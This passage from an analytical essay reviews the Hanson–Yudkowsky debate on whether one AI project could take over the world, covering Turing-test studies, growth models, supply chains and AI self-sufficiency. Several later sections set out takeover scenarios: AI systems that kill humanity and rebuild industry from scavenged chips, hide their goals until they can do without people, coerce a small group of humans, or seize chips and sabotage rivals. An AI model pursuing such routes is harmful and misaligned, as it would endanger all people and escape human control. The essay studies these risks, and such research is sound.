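That is still far too much computing for a desktop. At a trillion operations a second, which is generous for 2008, even 10^25 operations would take about 300,000 years. Yudkowsky's guess was about running a finished mind, which takes far less computing than training one, but a project that has to discover the mind must do the training as well. A project that relies on its algorithms therefore still needs a great many chips, and much of the industry buys them from the same few suppliers.

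The AI researcher Paul Christiano has criticized Yudkowsky for expecting real AI to come from a small group rather than a large industry. AI projects now cost billions of dollars, and Christiano thinks nine people taking over the world looks, if anything, even less plausible than in 2008. People now ask whether a $10 trillion company could grow explosively to $300 trillion. He called that "just not the same game in any qualitative sense."

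This is a strong point against the "brain in a box in a basement", although Byrnes still defends a version of the small-project story. It is a weaker point against takeover in general, because a giant company has less growing to do. Growing from $10 trillion to $300 trillion takes about five doublings, whereas a group that starts with one ten-thousandth of world output needs more than thirteen to match the world. But a giant company also has more investors, suppliers and regulators watching it, which may matter more.

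### The Turing-test forecast

In his essay, Hanson forecast that a single program able to pass a Turing test would come late. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports the earlier of two relevant experiments at the University of California, San Diego. Participants talked for five minutes with either a person or a machine. They judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for real people and 22% for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

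The later experiment, reported in Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), was closer to Alan Turing's original proposal. Each interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time, again for five minutes, and then chose which one was human. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and analyzed 1,023 games. In some conditions, they instructed the model to play a shy young person who used slang and knew internet culture. An interrogator who guessed at random would mistake the machine for the human half the time.

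| System | Undergraduates who picked it as human | Prolific participants who did |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 did significantly better than the real people it competed against. Interrogators were probably not just guessing, since ELIZA scored low. But the test was fairly easy, and would have been harder with longer conversations and expert judges. The median game had eight messages, and interrogators made small talk in 61% of games but probed knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

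Even so, Hanson's forecast looks wrong. He expected collectively superhuman software to come much earlier, but it had not arrived when GPT-4.5 passed. He also seems to have assumed that someone would have to build a program specially to pass, but the researchers only had to give a general-purpose model the right instructions.

When used, language models have the independence from context that Hanson associated with such a program, since the same model can help a lawyer, a programmer or a student. But developers make them from text that millions of people wrote, on chips from a worldwide supply chain, with methods that many groups worked out. Hanson was wrong about how soon general software would appear, but right that making it would require help from much of the world.

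### Importing without sharing

In 2008, a reader commenting on Hanson's excerpts objected that a company can depend on the rest of the world without having to give anything back. The reader was worried about firms like Google, which take from the rest of the world but keep some of what they build, rather than about isolated groups. Such a firm can develop a private, self-improving set of tools. It gives up only the money it could have made by selling them, and it can bear that cost a little at a time.

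This exposes a gap in Hanson's first condition, which asks whether a group can make progress on its own advances alone. An importer fails that test and may still pull ahead, because its rivals get the same public advances and the private ones make the difference. A simple model, which does not come from the debate, shows how much. Suppose that a project's private discoveries would by themselves double its ability every *d* months, and that each discovery reaches its rivals after *L* months. If the rivals make no private discoveries of their own, the project's lead settles at a factor of

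2^(*L*/*d*).

| Private discoveries double ability every | Lead if secrets last 6 months | Lead if secrets last 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 3 months | 4 times | 16 times |
| 1 month | 64 times | about 4,000 times |

In the formula, the project's lead depends on how fast it makes its own discoveries and how long it can keep them private, not on how much it imports. If rivals make private discoveries at the same rate, no project gains a lead.

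The evidence on secrecy is incomplete. The best open-weight models are some months behind the strongest public ones, which suggests that much of what companies learn leaks or that others soon rediscover it. But this comparison leaves out any models that companies have not released. A company that kept its strongest models for internal use would be following something like UberTool's plan, in which the best tools improve only their owner's work.

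AI that does more of the research could also shorten *d*. Algorithmic advances are particularly suited to this kind of lead because a company can use one without building a factory that outsiders would notice. They are also easy to steal or copy, because an idea that took months to find may fit in a short document.

The best protection against a runaway importer is probably several companies close in capability, each making its own private discoveries. Outsiders cannot easily tell how far apart the companies' internal models are, and that gap matters more for Hanson's first condition than the gap between their public models.

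### People outside the exchange

Sharing among AI projects makes it harder for one of them to take over, but it does not guarantee humans a place in the resulting economy. A reader of *seq rerun dreams of autarky*, a later repost of Hanson's excerpts, argued that a fast AI would find it easier to copy itself than to bring humans up to speed, and that interdependence does not help people who are not part of it. Yudkowsky had similarly warned that several AIs might trade improvements, reach a compromise and take off together without caring about humanity. Neither scenario requires a lone project, so evidence that Hanson was right about sharing does not count against them.

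Hanson continued to expect broad growth. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply from someone who remained much more worried than he was, quotes a later summary of his position. Hanson wrote that if past trends continue, the world economy will probably enter a transition within the next few centuries. The transition would last roughly a decade, after which the economy might double every few months or faster. He noted that past growth rates had been fairly steady because most innovations are tiny compared with the world economy.

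A decade would give other groups time to copy whoever went first. But once the economy was doubling every three months, a group six months behind would produce only a quarter as much as if it had kept up. Information would have to leak much faster for followers to stay as close as they are now.

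## Whether an AI-led project could become self-sufficient, 2025 and 2026

Hanson's case against a lone takeover assumes that a small group has too few people to replace what it gets from everyone else. An AI project might escape this limit by copying its workers. Self-sufficiency could then mean any of three things:

- independence from other firms' ideas, if the project makes all the discoveries its progress depends on
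- independence from outside goods, if it makes its own chips, machines and electricity
- independence from human labor, if machines do all its work, down to mining and repairs

A project can have one of these kinds of independence without the others. AI systems that outlived humanity would have to do without outside goods and human labor, but they could still use everything people had written down. Hanson's first condition requires only independence from other people's ideas. Goods and labor matter more for his second condition, because suppliers and workers can stop a project that still needs them.

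### Growth that favors the largest economy

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, August 2025), Tom Davidson considers whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce nearly everything without attacking anyone. He starts from the fact that economies have so far grown roughly exponentially. If two countries grow at the same exponential rate, the larger one stays ahead by the same ratio.

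Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do both mental and physical work. A country can then spend its output on more AI and robots, which add to its labor and so to its output. He argues this makes growth superexponential, meaning that the percentage growth rate rises as the economy gets larger. The larger country then grows faster than the smaller one and widens its lead. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.

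The following example is not Davidson's. Two economies that neither trade nor copy each other start at 60 and 40. Each grows according to

d*Y*/d*t* = *aY*^1.5, which gives 1/√*Y* = 1/√*Y*₀ − *at*/2,

where *Y* is output, *Y*₀ is output at the start, *t* is time, and *a* is the same constant for both.

| Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 120 | 69 | 63% |
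| 600 | 205 | 75% |
| 6,000 | 569 | 91% |
| 60,000 | 913 | 98.5% |
| infinite | about 1,190 | 100% |

Physical limits would stop growth long before the last row. Davidson's own equation, d*Y*/d*t* = *kY*², is steeper, and with the same starting points it leaves the smaller economy at 120. He notes that a leader that reached the limits of technology would stop growing, so others could catch up. To make its lead permanent, it might have to seize scarce resources first, such as solar energy in space.

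The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it cut itself off, the other three quarters could trade among themselves and, as the larger economy, outgrow it. So a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks the United States might reach that share, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. The United States and its allies already produce more than half. Britain's share could rise that much even though, as Hanson observes, Britain gained little on its neighbors, because they were growing too.

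For a small isolated project, the argument favors Hanson. If a project with 1% of world output cuts itself off, and both sides follow the equation in the example, the project grows by only 24% by the time the rest of the world's output reaches infinity. To get there first, it would need a constant *a* about ten times the world's. With one ten-thousandth of world output, it would need one about a hundred times the world's. Starting size mattered little in the catch-up formula, which allowed a small group to sustain any doubling time, but it matters a lot if scale speeds up growth. In that case, a small project loses to an integrated world unless its technology is far better or it grows by trading.

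### Suppliers and copying

Davidson considers the objection that no country is self-sufficient. Firms in different countries carry out the many steps of making advanced chips, and the United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about chip-making machines before it could produce more chips alone. He accepts that a sudden break would greatly reduce output. But he argues that if every country's output fell to a third, a country that began with more than half of world output would still have more than half. It could also separate gradually, or use the threat of separation to get terms that let it keep pulling ahead. Once an economy doubles every year or even every week, a temporary loss may seem minor compared with lasting dominance.

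This answer depends heavily on both sides' output falling by the same factor. If a leader with 60% of output falls to a third of its former level while the rest falls only to two thirds, the leader is left with 20% of the original total and the rest with about 27%, so the leader loses its majority. Which side loses more depends on who makes the parts that are hardest to replace, which can't be inferred from total output.

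Davidson is more troubled by copying, since followers can steal or imitate what a leader has to discover. He points out that OpenAI made its reasoning model o1 much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how performance rose with computing power. Rivals can also train their models on the answers of any AI a company sells, and take apart any robot they can buy. American companies would compete to sell AI to German factories, for example, so much of the new machinery would be in Germany. He concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks an alliance extending its export controls is most likely to try.

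Members of an alliance might also hesitate to leave others behind because they could be next. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks that a common ideology might hold the winners together and that a single country's government could stop part of the country from breaking away.

### A company that keeps trading

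A company would be easier to coordinate than a country, but it would start much smaller. In an appendix, Davidson calls it unlikely but surprisingly plausible that one company could outgrow the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more than half of the world's physical capital before a rival caught up. The world has about $400 trillion of productive capital. A company with $1 trillion and a nine-month lead would have to double its capital every month, which would bring it to $512 trillion. Davidson expected a doubling time of about a year when AI first became able to do all human work, so he thought the company would probably not succeed.

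Davidson moved somewhat toward the other side in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. A reader asked why he had used the initial doubling time when growth should speed up later. He agreed that the company would have better AI, and more time for experiments with robots, by the end of a burst of progress in AI software. But he would still bet against the most plausible scenario he could find, in which the company has a six-month lead, about $250 billion of capital, and robots that can double their numbers in about a month at first and faster after that.

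In a related exchange, a commenter argued that the company would not need to cut itself off. It could sell profitable products and its second-best AI, spend the money on raw materials and labor, and keep its best AI to build its own robot economy. Once that economy was larger than everyone else's, the money would hardly matter. This is close to UberTool, except that the company sells far more as it grows.

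Davidson replied that suppliers such as ASML and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC would have a strong bargaining position. They could demand a large share of the AI company's profits, or wait six months and deal with the next company instead. He doubted that the company could get around them by hacking, because they keep important data on machines without internet connections and in people's heads. Buying directly from ASML's own suppliers would take many months, since ASML's factories contain many years of those suppliers' output. The commenter thought that a company with vastly better AI could buy, trick or outmaneuver such firms, and might sabotage its rivals so that the suppliers had no other company to wait for.

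The trading company is probably the hardest takeover scenario for Hanson to answer, because it exploits the division of labor instead of leaving it. Interdependence still gives some protection, since a supplier that is hard to replace can claim more of the gains and slow the company down. But the supplier's threat to wait works only while another company is close behind.

Outproducing everyone might not amount to a takeover either. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Davidson in the LessWrong discussion that the United States cannot dominate Russia or North Korea, largely because both have nuclear weapons, even though its economy is 15 times Russia's and 1,000 times North Korea's. Davidson accepted that he had overlooked this, but replied that a large enough lead in technology would probably let a country disable those weapons at some point. That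 may be true, but it is a claim about weapons, and economic growth alone doesn't show that Hanson's second condition would be met.

### When a lead feeds on itself

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) of the research institute RAND modeled a race between two blocs to find out when a temporary lead becomes lasting. A leader has a decisive economic advantage if ordinary economic feedback keeps widening its lead until the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance in time. The term describes an ability to dominate, whether or not the leader wants to.

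In the simplest case, computing hardware is plentiful, investment adjusts quickly, and the initial head start has faded. Let *x* be the leader's remaining lead in the quality of its AI and *z* its lead in how widely it uses AI, both measured in logarithms. Then

d*x*/d*t* = *λ*ₓ*x* + *βz*
d*z*/d*t* = *ρx* + *λ*_z *z*.

The two *λ* terms are negative if copying and catching up shrink the leads. *β* measures how much a bloc learns about improving AI by using it, and *ρ* measures how much improving AI widens its use. Even if both *λ* terms are negative, so that each part of the lead would fade by itself, the gap grows whenever *βρ* is larger than *λ*ₓ*λ*_z, and the lead can become permanent. For example, if each *λ* is −0.2, the gap grows when *β* and *ρ* are both just above 0.2.

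There are two other routes. In the first, *λ*ₓ is positive, meaning better AI directly speeds up the search for still better AI, as in Yudkowsky's account. In the second, the leader can spend its extra income on hardware faster than the follower can, so a shortage of chips protects the leader instead of holding it back.

Sytsma ran about 4,000 simulations with widely varying assumptions. The lead died out in roughly a fifth of them, and in about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within twenty years. Self-reinforcing AI progress was present in 96% of the runs that reached this hundredfold gap, and these took about ten years on average to get there. Once the gap was fivefold, a medium-strength package of controls on the leader's technology and hardware prevented a hundredfold gap in 68% of the runs without self-reinforcing progress, but in only 6% of the runs with it.

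The proportions are a poor guide to how likely any of this is. The simulations drew *λ*ₓ evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, so five draws in eight were positive, and with plentiful hardware a positive value is enough to make the lead grow. The conditions are more useful because they show what one would have to measure. The model also has each bloc make a single all-purpose good, so it leaves out the kind of dependence Hanson had in mind, where the leader could run short of a part that only the other side makes.

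### Managing without human workers

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluator METR, proposed a much stricter test in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She defined a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with their chips, power supply, factories and robots, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. To avoid shutting down, it would have to repair and replace everything it runs on. To grow, it could at first make its software more efficient, but eventually it would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips, and build data centers and power stations. Over a longer period, it would also need new science to get around shortages.

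Cotra thought such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. The milestone matters to her because AI systems that killed everyone before reaching it would destroy themselves too. She doesn't think takeover requires it, since AI systems might gain control while still making people do essential physical work.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagreed by decades about when AI could become self-sufficient. Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots, put the chance of it happening within twenty years at less than 10%. His median was fifty years, and he gave a 10 or 20% chance that it would never happen.

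Lee's main reason is that physical technology spreads slowly even after it works. Six years earlier, he had visited George Mason University to see small sidewalk robots that delivered lunch. They seemed to work very well, and he wrote that they might soon be everywhere. The company that makes them has grown a great deal since, but the robots are still not everywhere. Humanoid robots are much harder to build. Human hands have a fine sense of touch and heal when cut, and a human body can work for decades, while a prototype robot might run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. Lee expected it to take ten to twenty years to get from a good prototype to the hundred million or billion cheap, reliable robots he thought might be necessary.

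Cotra replied that manufacturers were already producing thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, and that the robots' control software probably limited them more than their bodies did. If so, better AI would make existing designs much more useful. She also thought AI might skip humanoid robots by directing laboratory research into tiny self-copying machines based on biology, though Lee expected such a new approach to take decades.

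They also disagreed about chip-making. Lee thought that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replied that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on this work, since they want many more chips than TSMC can make. She also argued that a sufficiently capable AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first, and learn by trial and error.

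Lee's point about unwritten knowledge is the modern version of Hanson's point about Engelbart, that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights spread across many people. Unwritten knowledge is a serious obstacle, but Lee's estimate of decades is for human learners, and Cotra predicts AI that learns faster. The delivery robots are also a weak comparison for chip plants because, as Lee noted, they didn't earn much profit.

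Lee's argument seems stronger when it comes to the last few tasks. He expects firms to use specialized machines for 95 to 99% of a job and hire people for the rest, because that is usually cheaper than a robot that can do everything. Those people have to be wherever the work is, including at a particular mine in Chile. Firms seeking profit might therefore bring AI close to independence from human labor without ever making it fully independent, much as Yudkowsky's nearly self-copying machine still needed one expensive chip from outside.

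Estimates of how many people an AI-led project would still need are guesses. Cotra guessed that tens of millions of people now support the world's AI systems, and Lee agreed. She thought millions of robots and only thousands of people might one day be enough, while Lee thought it would take far more people, perhaps tens of millions. Cotra wanted someone to map the whole supply chain and track how many people it needs over time, because once that number falls to thousands, an AI could get by with a small group it had coerced or won over. Lee would watch the number, cost and ease of repair of humanoid robots in particular. A rapid rise in their number would persuade him that he was wrong, even if the robots were not very good.

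### The basement and the chips already in the world

AI Impacts, a research group, had earlier argued that an AI that killed all humans would also be killing itself. It would lose the people who run the power grid, and its graphics chips would last only about five to seven years. Replacement chips come from one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, with only a few key firms at each step. The AI might be able to learn everything the people in these industries know, but it could not be confident of that without testing its skills, and people would notice an AI making semiconductors much more easily than one lying about its goals. Hanson similarly argued in 2008 that an AI would struggle to build an industry unnoticed. AI Impacts' argument gives a cautious AI a good reason to wait, but it doesn't show how long the AI would have to wait.

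Byrnes expects a new kind of AI, modeled more closely on how the human brain learns, to need so little computing power that one gaming graphics chip could train and run a system with human ability at human speed. The world would then already have enough chips for hundreds of millions of these systems. He thinks they could wipe out humanity after very little preparation and run on existing hardware while they rebuilt industry, so they would not need a working chip plant at first.

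In an online exchange, a defender of this possibility imagined one very capable AI left with a chip, a solar panel and two robots. The robots scavenge more chips and panels, and each new set runs another copy of the AI. The defender thought chips could last for decades if the robots kept them cool and free of dust, and that a new supply chain could be simpler than today's, which firms have designed to keep costs low. For instance, the AI could draw chip circuits with electron beams, using machines that are much slower than ASML's but far easier to build. It could fill enormous warehouses with these machines to make up for their slowness. A critic objected that the power grid would fail within days, but agreed that the AI could rebuild, slowly and painfully, if its panels did not depend on the grid.

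This is a reasonable answer to AI Impacts if the AI needs as little hardware as Byrnes expects. An AI that needs large data centers could not keep one running with scavenged panels and a pair of robots.

The low hardware requirement also supports the first half of Byrnes's story, the "brain in a box in a basement". He estimates that once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, making it far more capable than humans will take only 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most about two calendar years. *AI 2027*, a scenario based on language models, puts the same step at millions of person-years. Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. Its design has to fit in a fairly small genome, and without modification it was enough for people to invent farming, science and computers.

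Byrnes also assumes, without arguing for it, that language models will not get there first. He does say that they learn almost entirely by imitating human text, which naturally limits them to existing human knowledge. That limit looks doubtful now that developers use language models to do research. A more efficient kind of AI may still be possible, but others would already have very capable systems when it arrived.

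A reader who expected slower progress replied to Byrnes that early versions of a new method are usually inefficient. The reader thought someone would probably use the same method on a much larger cluster to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superhuman AI on a gaming chip. Developers would also combine it with language models as soon as that helped. The companies with the most computing power would therefore benefit first, and the basement project would arrive late. Byrnes had already written that he could not see what would slow the new method down once it began to work. The brain shows that an efficient design is possible, but it is weak evidence of how quickly people could improve a poor first version.

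Even the basement project would borrow most of its ideas. Byrnes expects its researchers to draw on 100,000 neuroscience papers when they get stuck, and he thinks people working openly on small models will lay the groundwork. He estimates that once the method is known, tens of thousands of groups could train such an AI. The first group would therefore rely on its own ideas only for the final step. It would keep its lead only until someone else took the same step, unless its AI had already used the time to seize more chips or stop its rivals.
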